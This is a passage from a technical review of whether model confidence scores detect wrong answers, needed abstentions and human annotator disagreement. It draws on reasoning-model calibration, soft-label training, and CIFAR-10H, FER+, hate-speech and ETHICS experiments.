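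Preference training affected abstention differently from calibration. Across Tülu 3 checkpoints, fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention. A model can therefore learn to say "I don't know" more often while its token probabilities become less accurate. A system prompt describing when to abstain also improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models.

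*AbstentionBench* measures what models write, so it does not test whether a threshold on token probabilities would have caught these failures. It might not have, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often invent the missing context. If a model assumes that the dog weighs 20 kg, the tokens of "100 mg" follow almost with certainty. A confidence score based only on the final answer would then be high, even though the answer depends on an invented weight.

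Other signals inside the network may be more useful. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

### An answer at the end of a long chain

The same problem affects questions that do have answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the reasoning models in Müller and colleagues' tests wrote 4,194 tokens on average. The probability of the final letter depends on everything before it:

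P(A | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(A | question, chain),

where the sum is over all the chains of reasoning that the model might write. Suppose 60% of the chains lead to A and 40% to B, and each ends by giving its own conclusion a probability of 99%. Anyone who reads the letter's probability after a single chain sees 99%, although the model would choose A only about 60% of the time.

Not all reasoning models behave this way. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early and ended with extreme probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options as they reasoned, and their final probabilities were often as well calibrated as those of base models, or better. The models differed by provider rather than by size, which suggests that training is responsible, but the providers' training methods are not public.

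Sampling several chains and counting their conclusions avoids the problem in the example. Of the four methods that Müller and colleagues tested on long answers, only this one gave well-calibrated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found it less reliable for base models reasoning through school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, even with only a weak plurality, so its share of the samples understated the model's accuracy. Part of the disagreement may arise because the two groups measured calibration differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, while Müller and colleagues' summary measure was the correlation between them, which stays high even if every confidence is 20 points too low.

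An engineer also has to decide when to estimate a model's confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the chance that a model will solve a question, estimated before it reasons, from the chance that a particular answer is right, estimated afterwards. It trains the model to report both, with a different target for each, and this improved calibration with little loss of performance. A system could use the earlier estimate to skip reasoning about questions the model is unlikely to solve.

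### When the provider withholds the numbers

For many commercial models, a customer cannot compute these scores at all. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked which ones return the logarithms of token probabilities, and for how many candidate tokens at each step:

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities | Most tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | yes | 20 |
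| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | depends on settings | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | depends on settings | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | no | – |
| All Claude models | – | no | – |

Whether OpenAI's models return log-probabilities appears to depend on whether reasoning is on. A developer's post on the company's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested three leading commercial models and could not run any of its 13 methods based on logits or internal states on them.

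Energy is harder to obtain than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) because even a full list of log-probabilities is not enough to compute it. The probabilities sum to 1, so an energy computed from their logs is always 0. Engineers who want to use energy need a model whose weights they can run themselves.

One substitute for token probabilities is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models mostly gave a few high values that were unrelated to accuracy. Hsiao had more success with ten leading commercial models, which judged whether source documents supported a claim. Warning the models in the prompt that they had been overconfident in the past reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for all ten. The gap fell from 12.7 to 7.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1 to 11.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

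Another substitute is a separate model that reads the question and the answer. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on responses from seven language models. It predicted whether new responses from those models were correct, with an AUROC of 86.2%, and it also worked to some extent on thirteen models that had contributed no training data. Training it requires knowing which answers were right, as did setting a threshold with Plaut and colleagues' 20 questions.

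## When would a confidence score reveal that people disagree?

Nearly all the tests so far measure how well a confidence score detects wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs. But a contested proposal may have no right answer, and the operator wants to know how people would divide over it. Whether the maximum softmax probability (MSP) reflects that division depends largely on how the dataset's builders handled individual votes before training.

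### Vote shares or certainty

Let πₖ be the share of people who would put an item in class k, and let qₖ be the network's probability for that class. If each training label comes from one person picked at random, the label is k with probability πₖ. The expected cross-entropy loss is then

−Σ πₖ ln qₖ = H(π) + KL(π‖q).

H(π) is the entropy of the votes, which the network cannot change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from π and is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the vote shares, and the MSP then equals the majority's share. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that a soft label, meaning the full distribution of votes, leads to the same minimum.

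A hard label keeps only the winning class. The loss is then −ln q for that class, which is lowest when q is 1, as *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) notes.

Suppose 60% of people find a proposal acceptable and 40% do not:

| Probability given to "acceptable" | Average loss, random person's label | Loss, majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

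If 60% of people would give a case the same label, a network trained on labels from randomly chosen people will have a confidence of 0.6, and will abstain if the threshold is 0.9. A network trained on majority labels will have a confidence of nearly 1 and act. The same happens if the hospital's ethics officer provides all the labels and is always consistent, because those labels contain no record of anyone else's opinion.

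The derivation says nothing about energy, because it fixes only the gap between the two logits and not their height.

### Small panels and large ones

Certainty is the network's best output only if the majority label would be the same for every panel of people. With three people drawn at random from the 60/40 population, the majority label is "acceptable" with a probability of 64.8%. If the network sees many such items and cannot tell which ones got an unusual panel, its best output is also 64.8%. The probability rises to 68.3% with five people and passes 90% with about 40.

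Majority labels from small, changing panels still carry some information about disagreement. This may partly explain why Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, found that even models trained only on aggregated labels were less confident on disputed social media posts. Most of those posts had two to five votes.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out the general case for a two-class model. Every annotator judges an item by the same weighted sum of its features, but makes random errors, most often near the boundary between the classes. A logistic regression fitted to all the individual votes recovers the right weights. One fitted to the majority votes of m annotators recovers their direction but inflates the logits by a factor proportional to √m. If the factor were exactly √m, the 60/40 item would get a confidence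 of 77% with nine annotators and 98% with a hundred.

In this model, inflation doesn't change the order of the items, so an engineer could raise the threshold and still catch the contested ones. But the result assumes that all annotators lean towards the same answer on every item, so dissent is only random error. Public disagreement over lung transplants is different, because most people on each side would probably give the same verdict if asked again. If 52% of a large panel rejected every proposal to favour people who have never smoked, all those proposals would be labelled "unacceptable". A network could learn that rule perfectly and place them as far from its boundary as proposals that everyone rejects.

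### Is disagreement noise or signal?

Majority voting makes most sense if the votes are imperfect measurements of a true label. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) take this view in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* and work out how much annotator error majority voting can tolerate while still recovering labels optimally. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) also models each vote as a possibly corrupted copy of the true label. One of Cheng and colleagues' datasets fits this description well because each bird in it is either an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak, two similar blue species. The dataset has 108 photographs, each labeled by 39 crowd workers.

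Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct target. They point to evidence that people's demographics influence which requests they consider polite. They trained small classifiers on either vote shares or majority labels for three tasks: judging politeness, judging whether one sentence implies another, and recognising difficult photographs. Compared with training on majority labels, training on vote shares reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' votes by 13% to 32%, with no significant loss of accuracy.

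Each view can be right about different datasets, depending on whether some further fact would settle the question. An ornithologist can identify the blue bird, but people who agree on all the medical facts may still disagree about the transplant list.

Keeping the individual votes is useful in both cases. On the bird photographs, Cheng and colleagues got better accuracy and calibration using all the votes than using the majority label. Their theory gives majority voting one advantage when the model of annotator behavior is wrong. Adding annotators then keeps improving a classifier fitted to majority votes, but eventually stops improving one fitted to all the votes. An engineer who has stored the votes can still use either method, which isn't possible if only the majority label was kept.

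### Calibration against a majority label

A network that has learned the vote shares can lose them if an engineer adjusts it to pass a standard calibration test. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes a perfect model that reports the exact vote shares. On items where people split 60/40, the model reports a confidence of 0.6, and its top class always matches the majority. The standard test compares this 60% confidence with 100% accuracy and records an error of 40 percentage points. The model would have to report 100% confidence on these items to pass.

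They showed the problem on part of ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that 100 people each judged as implication, contradiction or neither. Its builders had chosen pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed. Against majority labels, the perfect model had a calibration error of 25 points, compared with 14 for RoBERTa, a language model trained in the usual way.

Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's error to 3 points, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the model with the voters on each item, using the entropy, the order of the classes or the whole distribution.

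Fitting a temperature to majority labels can also make the probabilities match the annotators' votes less well. Tao and colleagues built a toy dataset of three clusters, with simulated annotators who were unanimous about two and split 70/30 over the third. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which sharpened the probabilities. Calibration error against the majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but error against labels drawn from the votes rose from 6.3% to 9.6%. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same bias in all nine combinations of model and dataset tested. The temperature that best matched the vote shares was 1.3 to 3.5 times the one fitted to hard labels.

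The remedy can require only one annotator's label per item. Tao and colleagues chose that label at random and used it to refit the temperature. On CIFAR-10H, which adds about 51 people's labels to each CIFAR-10 test photograph, this reduced one network's error against the votes from 4.3% to 1.5%, which was as good as using all the votes. With two classes, though, changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the items, so refitting can correct a threshold that is too lenient but can't reveal a dispute over an item the network ranks among its surest cases.

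### What has to hold

For the MSP to show disagreement on a new item, five conditions have to hold:

- the training data keeps individual votes
- nobody has filtered out the contested items
- the annotators represent the people whose disagreement matters
- the network fits the votes well without memorising them
- the new item resembles the training items

Many datasets don't meet the first condition. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet provide a single label per image, and Cheng and colleagues report that ImageNet's creators no longer have the individual annotators' labels. One label per item can be enough if annotators are assigned at random, because the network can pool similar items that went to different people. It can't do this if one person labels all the transplant proposals and another labels all the parking proposals.

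Filtering removes the examples from which a network could learn to recognize disagreement. *Mind the GAP* (2018), a collection of ambiguous pronouns, discarded 194 cases on which three annotators reached no consensus. Removing annotators can do similar damage, and *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that filtering out spammers distorts the distribution of labels. If a filter drops annotators who often disagree with the majority, and this removes half of the dissenters on the 60/40 proposal, the majority's share rises from 60% to 75%.

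The MSP can reflect disagreement only among the people who voted. If hospital staff approve a proposal by 95 to 5 and the public is evenly split, a model that exactly matches the staff's vote shares has an MSP of 0.95 and acts instead of abstaining. Dogah notes that the two datasets in that study, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, came from English-speaking annotators and may not represent other cultures.

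Labels from a classifier are a poor substitute for human votes. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to relabel handwritten digits, including blends of two digits that a classifier had labeled. The majority human label differed from the classifier's on about 33% of the blends. Networks fitted the classifier's labels easily, but their uncertainty did not match the human annotators'.

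A network that is too simple may fail to separate contested items from agreed ones. If half the items in a group are unanimous and half are split 60/40, and the network can't distinguish them, its confidence will be 80% for all of them. A network that is too flexible can memorise the single vote recorded for each item and become certain of it. Small models can be overconfident too. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) found this in logistic regression with fewer inputs per image than training images, even when the labels came from a model of exactly the right form.

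Soft labels may also help less when each item has too few votes. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) used Reddit comments with three to five votes each, spread over 28 emotions. Predictions from three standard methods were slightly closer to the annotators' votes when the methods were trained on majority labels than when they were trained on vote shares. A fourth method did about equally well with both. Three votes give only a very rough estimate of how a population would divide among 28 options.

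The last condition is the hardest to meet for a system that searches for new proposals. The loss only constrains the network to match the votes on the training distribution. A network could learn the vote shares perfectly for every familiar kind of proposal and still be confident about an unfamiliar one, just as Li and colleagues' car and truck classifier was confident about dogs.

### Familiar or novel, agreed or contested

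People can agree or disagree about a proposal whether it is familiar or novel. The table shows what would happen to four proposals at the hospital. The energy column assumes that energy works as intended, with low values for familiar inputs and high values for novel ones.

| Proposal | Kind | MSP, trained on individual votes | MSP, trained on majority labels | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put hand gel at every ward entrance | Familiar, agreed | High: acts | High: acts | Low: acts |
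| Move people who have never smoked up the transplant list | Familiar, contested | About 50%: asks | Near 100%: acts | Low: acts |
| Print medicine labels in invisible ink | Novel, agreed | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | High: asks |
| Let a chatbot imitate dead patients for their relatives | Novel, contested | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | High: asks |

Everyone would reject the invisible ink proposal. But if the classifier was trained only on routine orders for labels and ink, which people always approved, it may classify the proposal as acceptable with high confidence.

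The energy column assumes a favorable case. In a two-class judge whose logits average zero, energy ranks proposals the same way the MSP does, so it adds nothing. Even when energy works as intended, a system using it acts on the transplant proposal and refers both novel ones without indicating which would divide people. That is safe if a person reviews every referral, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether one reviewer is enough or whether to consult the public.

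An operator could combine a familiarity check with the MSP of a model trained on individual votes, as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* combines feature density with softmax entropy. Together they would distinguish the two familiar proposals from each other and from the two novel ones. To learn whether a novel proposal is contested, the hospital would still have to ask people.

Some evidence suggests that one score will not detect both ambiguous and abnormal images well. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) tested 16 methods for detecting doubtful images. The methods best at finding images with several valid labels were worse at finding corrupted, invalid or deliberately altered images, and vice versa.

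### Low confidence without a dispute

The MSP can also raise a false alarm. If a photograph of a dog is so blurred that it could show a fox, a well-trained network may output an MSP of 50%. People shown the blurred photograph may also be split, but their disagreement is about what the picture shows, and they would all say "dog" if they saw a sharper version.

Written proposals can be unclear in the same way. "Change the visiting hours" might divide people only because it doesn't state the new hours. The right response is to find out the hours, which is quicker and more useful than a public consultation. Weiss and colleagues describe a similar case, where an ultrasound image has too little information to show whether a patient has cancer. A reliable probability of cancer would let the patient decide whether to have further tests.

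Sometimes a classifier gives a clear image a low confidence score. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 images, out of 10,000 handwritten digits, on which a classifier's probabilities had the highest entropy. A trigger that used this score to find disputed images would have sent all 300 to people, but Weiss and colleagues judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The rest included images that were not valid digits and clear digits that were difficult for the classifier.

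### What votes leave out

Even if a network predicts vote shares accurately, the same split can have very different causes. A lone dissenter may have clicked the wrong button, which is why *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) used only items with at least four annotators. Pavlovic and colleagues list other causes, including different readings of the instructions, different background knowledge and items that belong to several categories. People may also have different tastes. A second vote from the same people would help separate slips from settled opinions, but most datasets record only one vote per person.

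Annotators can be confident and still disagree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 6 as they judged whether a text or an image supported a statement. Confidence was highest on unanimous items but stayed fairly high on split ones, which suggests that people were often confident in conflicting interpretations. A vote share of 60% doesn't distinguish confident disagreement from everyone guessing. It also gives a mild preference the same weight as a serious objection.

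Finally, people can agree because they have all misunderstood. Suppose a hundred people approve a plan to share anonymous patient records with "research partners", and none of them realises that one partner is an insurer that can work out who the patients are. A network trained on such unanimous votes would give a confidence of nearly 100%, which would be correct as a prediction of how people vote. Cheng and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming that every annotator leans towards the correct answer. People's objections would emerge only if someone explained the plan properly and held the vote again.

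## Are models less confident on items that divide human annotators?

Training a network on one label per item does little to make it reproduce how people would split. Such networks tend to be less confident on disputed items, but the tendency is usually weak. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) therefore lets through many items that divided annotators.

### Eight image models

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with human annotators on two datasets, CIFAR-10H and FER+. CIFAR-10H comes from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), for which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small photographs into ten classes, giving every image about 51 votes. For FER+, up to ten people sorted each small greyscale picture of a face into one of eight expressions, such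 as fear, sadness and contempt.

Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned classifiers from three families of pretrained networks on CIFAR-10's single labels or on the majority votes in FER+. They measured human disagreement by the entropy of the votes, scaled from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split over all the classes), and computed its rank correlation with the MSP. The correlation would be −1 if the more disputed image always got the lower confidence, and 0 if disagreement and confidence were unrelated.

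| Models | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.47, 0.45, 0.42 |
| EfficientNet B0, B1 and B2 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 | 0.44, 0.55, 0.41 |
| MobileNetV3 Small and Large | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.45 |

As a rough guide, if both quantities followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that the model was less confident on the more disputed of two random images about 62% of the time. At 0.55, the figure would be 69%. Guessing would give 50%.

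Using all eight models together helped only slightly. The average entropy of their predictions correlated with human disagreement at 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+. The split among their top answers correlated less strongly, at 0.32 and 0.42.

### When all the models agree and people don't

Singh and Pakrashi also sorted the images by whether the annotators were unanimous and whether all eight models chose the same class:

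| Annotators | Models | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Divided | Unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Unanimous | Divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Divided | Divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

They call the second row a critical failure, because the models' agreement hides a split among people. (The models could still agree on a class with low confidence, so a threshold on the MSP might catch some of these images.)

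The 50.4% overstates the problem, because a single stray vote out of 51 is enough to make an image "divided". Peterson and colleagues asked people to work quickly as well as accurately, and removed only those who scored below 75% on some obvious test images. If every annotator clicked a wrong label 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on only 0.98⁵¹, or 36%, of perfectly clear images. In the real data they agreed on 35.7%. Some photographs really are hard to make out, so the typical misclick rate must be lower than 2%, but misclicks could still explain much of the 50.4%.

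The FER+ figure is better evidence of real disagreement. If each of the ten annotators misclicked 2% of the time, they would split on only 18% of clear images, but they actually split on 72% of images.

Images that split the models had usually divided people too. On CIFAR-10H, annotators disagreed on 85% of the images that split the models, compared with 64% of all images. But the models split on only 22% of the images that divided annotators, so agreement among the models is weak evidence that people agree. On FER+, the models split on 54% of the images that divided annotators.

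When the models answered unanimously on images that divided annotators, their answer nearly always matched the dataset's label. The exceptions were 8 of 5,044 images on CIFAR-10H and 103 of 1,195 on FER+. A trigger meant to catch mistakes should let most of these images through, so good results on error detection are little evidence that a trigger can detect disagreement.

### What a threshold of 0.95 lets through

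Singh and Pakrashi then kept only the images on which the eight models' average confidence was above 0.95. The last row of the table follows from their other figures.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images above the threshold | 84.0% | 49.1% |
| Average human disagreement, all images | 0.075 | 0.247 |
| Average human disagreement, above the threshold | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Average human disagreement, below the threshold | 0.17 | 0.33 |

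Images below the confidence threshold are, on average, two to three times as disputed as those above it. But the images above it, which the system would handle alone, still account for about 64% of all annotator disagreement on CIFAR-10H and 31% on FER+. To get down to 31% on FER+, the system would have to send half the images to a person.

Much of the remaining disagreement is mild. On CIFAR-10H, one dissenting vote out of 51 gives an image a score of 0.042, so an average of 0.057 is little more than one dissenter per image. The FER+ average of 0.156 is the score of an image on which one annotator in ten dissents. These averages may still include a few images on which annotators split about evenly, which are the images an operator would most want to see.

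### Hateful posts

Text classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 annotators had judged whether the posts were hateful, with about three votes per post. When BERT was trained on the majority labels, its softmax uncertainty correlated moderately with the annotators' disagreement. Uncertainty estimated with Monte Carlo dropout correlated about as strongly.

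Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) reported a more pessimistic result in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*. They trained a larger language model on the majority labels of about 42,000 posts, then plotted its confidence separately for posts on which all annotators agreed and posts with at least one dissenter. Confidence was mostly high in both groups. Training on the annotators' votes lowered it somewhat, but it stayed high on most of the disputed posts.

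By contrast, Anand and colleagues found that their models were less confident on disputed posts. Across three collections, confidence correlated with the share of annotators who agreed with the majority, at 0.37 to 0.45. Khurana and colleagues also used one of these collections.

These findings are more compatible than they seem. With a correlation of about 0.4, a model can still assign high confidence to many disputed posts, and Khurana and colleagues compared plots instead of computing a correlation.

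Anand and colleagues also defined confidence differently from the MSP, as the probability that the model gave to the majority label, averaged over five passes through the training data. Suppose annotators voted two to one that a post is hateful, and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 10%. Its confidence is then 0.1 by their definition, but its MSP is 0.9, so a trigger based on the MSP would not abstain. Their measure also requires the majority label, so an operator could not compute it for a new post.

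### Why the results differ

The amount of real disagreement in a dataset limits how high the correlation between model uncertainty and annotator disagreement can be. In CIFAR-10H, annotators agree almost unanimously on most images, so whether an image has zero, one or two dissenters is partly chance, which no model could predict. Singh and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing 1,103 of the images to cover all levels of disagreement. On these images, the entropy of a network trained on majority labels had a correlation of 0.35 with the entropy of the votes. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) reports correlations of only 0.21 to 0.24 for five of the six methods tested on a random sample of the full dataset. The two groups used different networks, so the selection of images may not be the only reason for the gap.

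Too few votes also hide any relationship, because they make the measured disagreement unreliable. Mendes and colleagues found almost no correlation on CIFAR-N, another relabelled version of the CIFAR photographs, for which they report about four to six votes per image.

Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the source of the training labels may be another cause. FER+ uses majority votes from small panels, which can still carry some information about disagreement, whereas CIFAR-10 gives each training image one fixed label. But FER+ is also a harder task. The two MobileNet models were about 78% accurate on it, compared with 93% and 95% on CIFAR-10H. Two datasets are too few to separate the effect of the labels from that of the difficulty.

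The choice of model matters too. EfficientNet B1 and B2 are versions of the same design, yet their correlations on FER+ were 0.55 and 0.41. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the training objective, training networks on CIFAR-10 to classify images, to model what the images look like, or to do a mixture of both. The mixtures matched the votes in CIFAR-10H better than either objective alone, although none of the networks were trained on those votes.

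Models are less confident on some images that people also find ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs that fit several labels. In Singh and Pakrashi's tests, both annotators and models were most divided over deer and cats on CIFAR-10H, and over contempt, disgust and fear on FER+. A network trained on one label per image can learn which classes are easily confused, but it has much less information about which particular images of deer will divide people.

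### Training on the votes

The most direct remedy is to train on soft labels, which reward a network for matching annotators' vote shares. The table compares how well model uncertainty correlates with human uncertainty under ordinary and soft-label training.

| Study | Items | One label per item | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-N | 0.00 | 0.09 |
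| Mendes and colleagues | Noisy photographs in 16 classes | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10H, 1,103 selected images | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Singh and colleagues | Sentence pairs with 100 votes each | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 0.34 to 0.47 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| Inoshita and Ueno | 23 emotions in Reddit comments | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Soft labels helped in six of the seven rows, but a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the image-to-image variation in annotator disagreement.

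The high figures for digits measure something slightly different. Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit, and the correlation is with the share of people who were unsure at least once. A smudged 7 would score high on this measure if ten people each hesitated over it, even if they all settled on 7. Pavlovic and colleagues also averaged the network's confidence in the correct label over the last five passes of training, so the result doesn't show how the MSP would behave on new digits.

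Soft labels did worse in only one row, where Inoshita and Ueno correlated the average uncertainty for each emotion with how often annotators disagreed about it. The correlation covers only 23 emotions, so small differences in it mean little.

Soft labels may appear to help because collecting more votes also corrects wrong labels, which should itself improve a network. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by training one network on the new majority labels and another on the full votes. On blended digits that divided annotators, the new majority labels raised the accuracy of LeNet, a small image network, by 4.4 percentage points, and the full votes raised it by another 4.4. The full votes also reduced the average distance between the network's probabilities and the votes, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 0.91 to 0.48.

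The main cost is collecting the votes. Peterson and colleagues paid each person $1.50, or about $3,900 for 10,000 images (39 cents per image). Fifty votes per image may be more than necessary, since Pavlovic and colleagues got their results with about six annotators per image, and Singh and colleagues saw gains on a politeness dataset with an average of 6.7 annotators per item.

When items have fewer annotator votes, training on soft labels can make a confidence trigger worse at screening out wrong answers. Most posts in Khurana and colleagues' data had one to five votes. With a confidence threshold set for 95% accuracy on answered posts, the network trained on majority labels could answer 48% of posts, while the network trained on soft labels could answer only 32%.

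### A separate output for each annotator

Soft labels record how many annotators chose each label but not which annotators chose it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by giving BERT 18 small output layers, one for each annotator of the Gab posts. The layers share the rest of the network, and each learns only from the posts its annotator labeled. For a new post, the network predicts 18 labels. If a share s of them are "hateful", the uncertainty is s(1 − s), which is highest when the labels split evenly.

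One post asked whether the Democrats were guilty of treason, and a quarter of its annotators had called it hateful. The ordinary network labelled it hateful, but 39% of the separate outputs did, which gives an uncertainty of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

This uncertainty correlated with the real disagreement at about 0.47, significantly higher than for softmax or dropout. A network trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, so an engineer who only wants to flag disputed posts may not need to model each annotator.

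Separate outputs add little computation. Training the network with separate outputs took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the ordinary network and 158.4 for 18 separate networks. It also predicted the majority label slightly better than the ordinary network, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 59.5 against 57.3.

However, the method needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators had judged about 4,800 posts each on average. In a collection of Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set. On that collection, the method predicted the majority label worse than the ordinary network for four of six emotions, though it still tracked disagreement better for five. Anand and colleagues found the same limit with a different annotator-aware model. On a collection where each person had judged only about 17 posts, the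 model usually learned to predict a single label per post with confidence, even when the annotators had disagreed.

A hospital that wanted a policy classifier of this kind would need the same panel to judge a very large number of proposals.

### Abstaining when the crowd would differ

Khurana and colleagues' method, Crowd-Calibrator, keeps the original classifier unchanged and adds a second model that estimates how a crowd would vote. The system abstains if the two models' probabilities differ too much.

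Suppose the classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 95% and the estimated crowd is split 60/40. Total variation, one of the distances Khurana and colleagues tried, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which is 0.35 here. If the classifier also said 60/40, the distance would be zero, and the system would answer on an item that clearly divides people. The researchers therefore added the entropy of the classifier's prediction to the score. The score is then 0.55 in the first case, 0.67 in the second, and about 0.1 when the classifier and the crowd are both nearly certain of the same answer.

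They estimated how a crowd would label sentence pairs by training on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes for each pair. No hate speech collection had that many votes per post, so they trained a small model of each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 posts in other collections, then combined the models' predictions.

The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. For Crowd-Calibrator, it shows the best version that Khurana and colleagues reported for each test set.

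| Test set | Confidence threshold | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same source as training | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| Hate speech, Founta | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Hate speech, Davidson | 56.9% | 61.7% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 55.6% | 83.0% |
| Sentence pairs, ChaosNLI | 67.2% | 75.6% |
| Sentence pairs, WANLI | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| Sentence pairs, ANLI | 45.0% | 52.9% |

When 90% accuracy was required on ChaosNLI, the system could answer 36% of the pairs using Crowd-Calibrator, compared with 8% using a confidence threshold. The comparison somewhat favours Crowd-Calibrator because its second model had trained on other ChaosNLI pairs and the original classifier had not.

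These figures measure mistakes against the recorded label, so they don't show how many disputed items the method catches. To find disputes, an operator could ignore the distance and refer every item on which the estimated crowd is split. Whether this works would depend entirely on how good the estimate is, which the table doesn't show.

### Items unlike the training data

Crowd-Calibrator beat the confidence threshold on Founta, Davidson, HateCheck, WANLI and ANLI, all of which were new to both of its models. The margin varied widely, and on ANLI its best version was barely better than guessing. The best version also depended on the dataset. Adding the entropy helped on WANLI and hurt on ANLI, and one set of annotators worked best for Davidson and HateCheck while another worked best for Founta. An operator who doesn't know what kind of item will arrive can't choose the right version in advance.

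Soft labels also improve classification on unfamiliar images. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10H and tested them on images increasingly unlike the training data. The last set contained unusual members of each class, such as a zebra that counts as a horse. Accuracy on this set rose from 49.4% with single labels to 51.4% with soft labels, and cross-entropy loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. On held-out CIFAR-10H images, the networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

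However, Peterson and colleagues scored the unfamiliar pictures against a single correct label. A network may be suitably unsure whether a zebra is a horse because the picture is unlike those it was trained on, even if every person asked would give the same answer. Testing whether its uncertainty follows human disagreement on the new pictures would require collecting votes on them as well.

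## Do the scores flag contested moral judgements and preferences?

Moral stories and people's preferences between two answers are closer than photographs of deer to what the hospital's policy classifier would have to judge. Low confidence only weakly indicated disagreement on moral stories, and it did not indicate disagreement at all for the usual kind of preference model.

### Stories that split the voters

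In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about right and wrong. In one of its tasks, a model reads a first-person story and judges whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. The longer stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

For a separate test, the researchers collected about 1,000 long stories on which the voters were split. They then checked whether models trained on the main task were less certain about these than about clear-cut stories:

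| Model | Accuracy on clear-cut scenarios | AUROC for spotting contested ones |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 58% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 69% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 56% |

All three models predicted the verdict well when people agreed, but two of them were barely better than chance at detecting disagreement.

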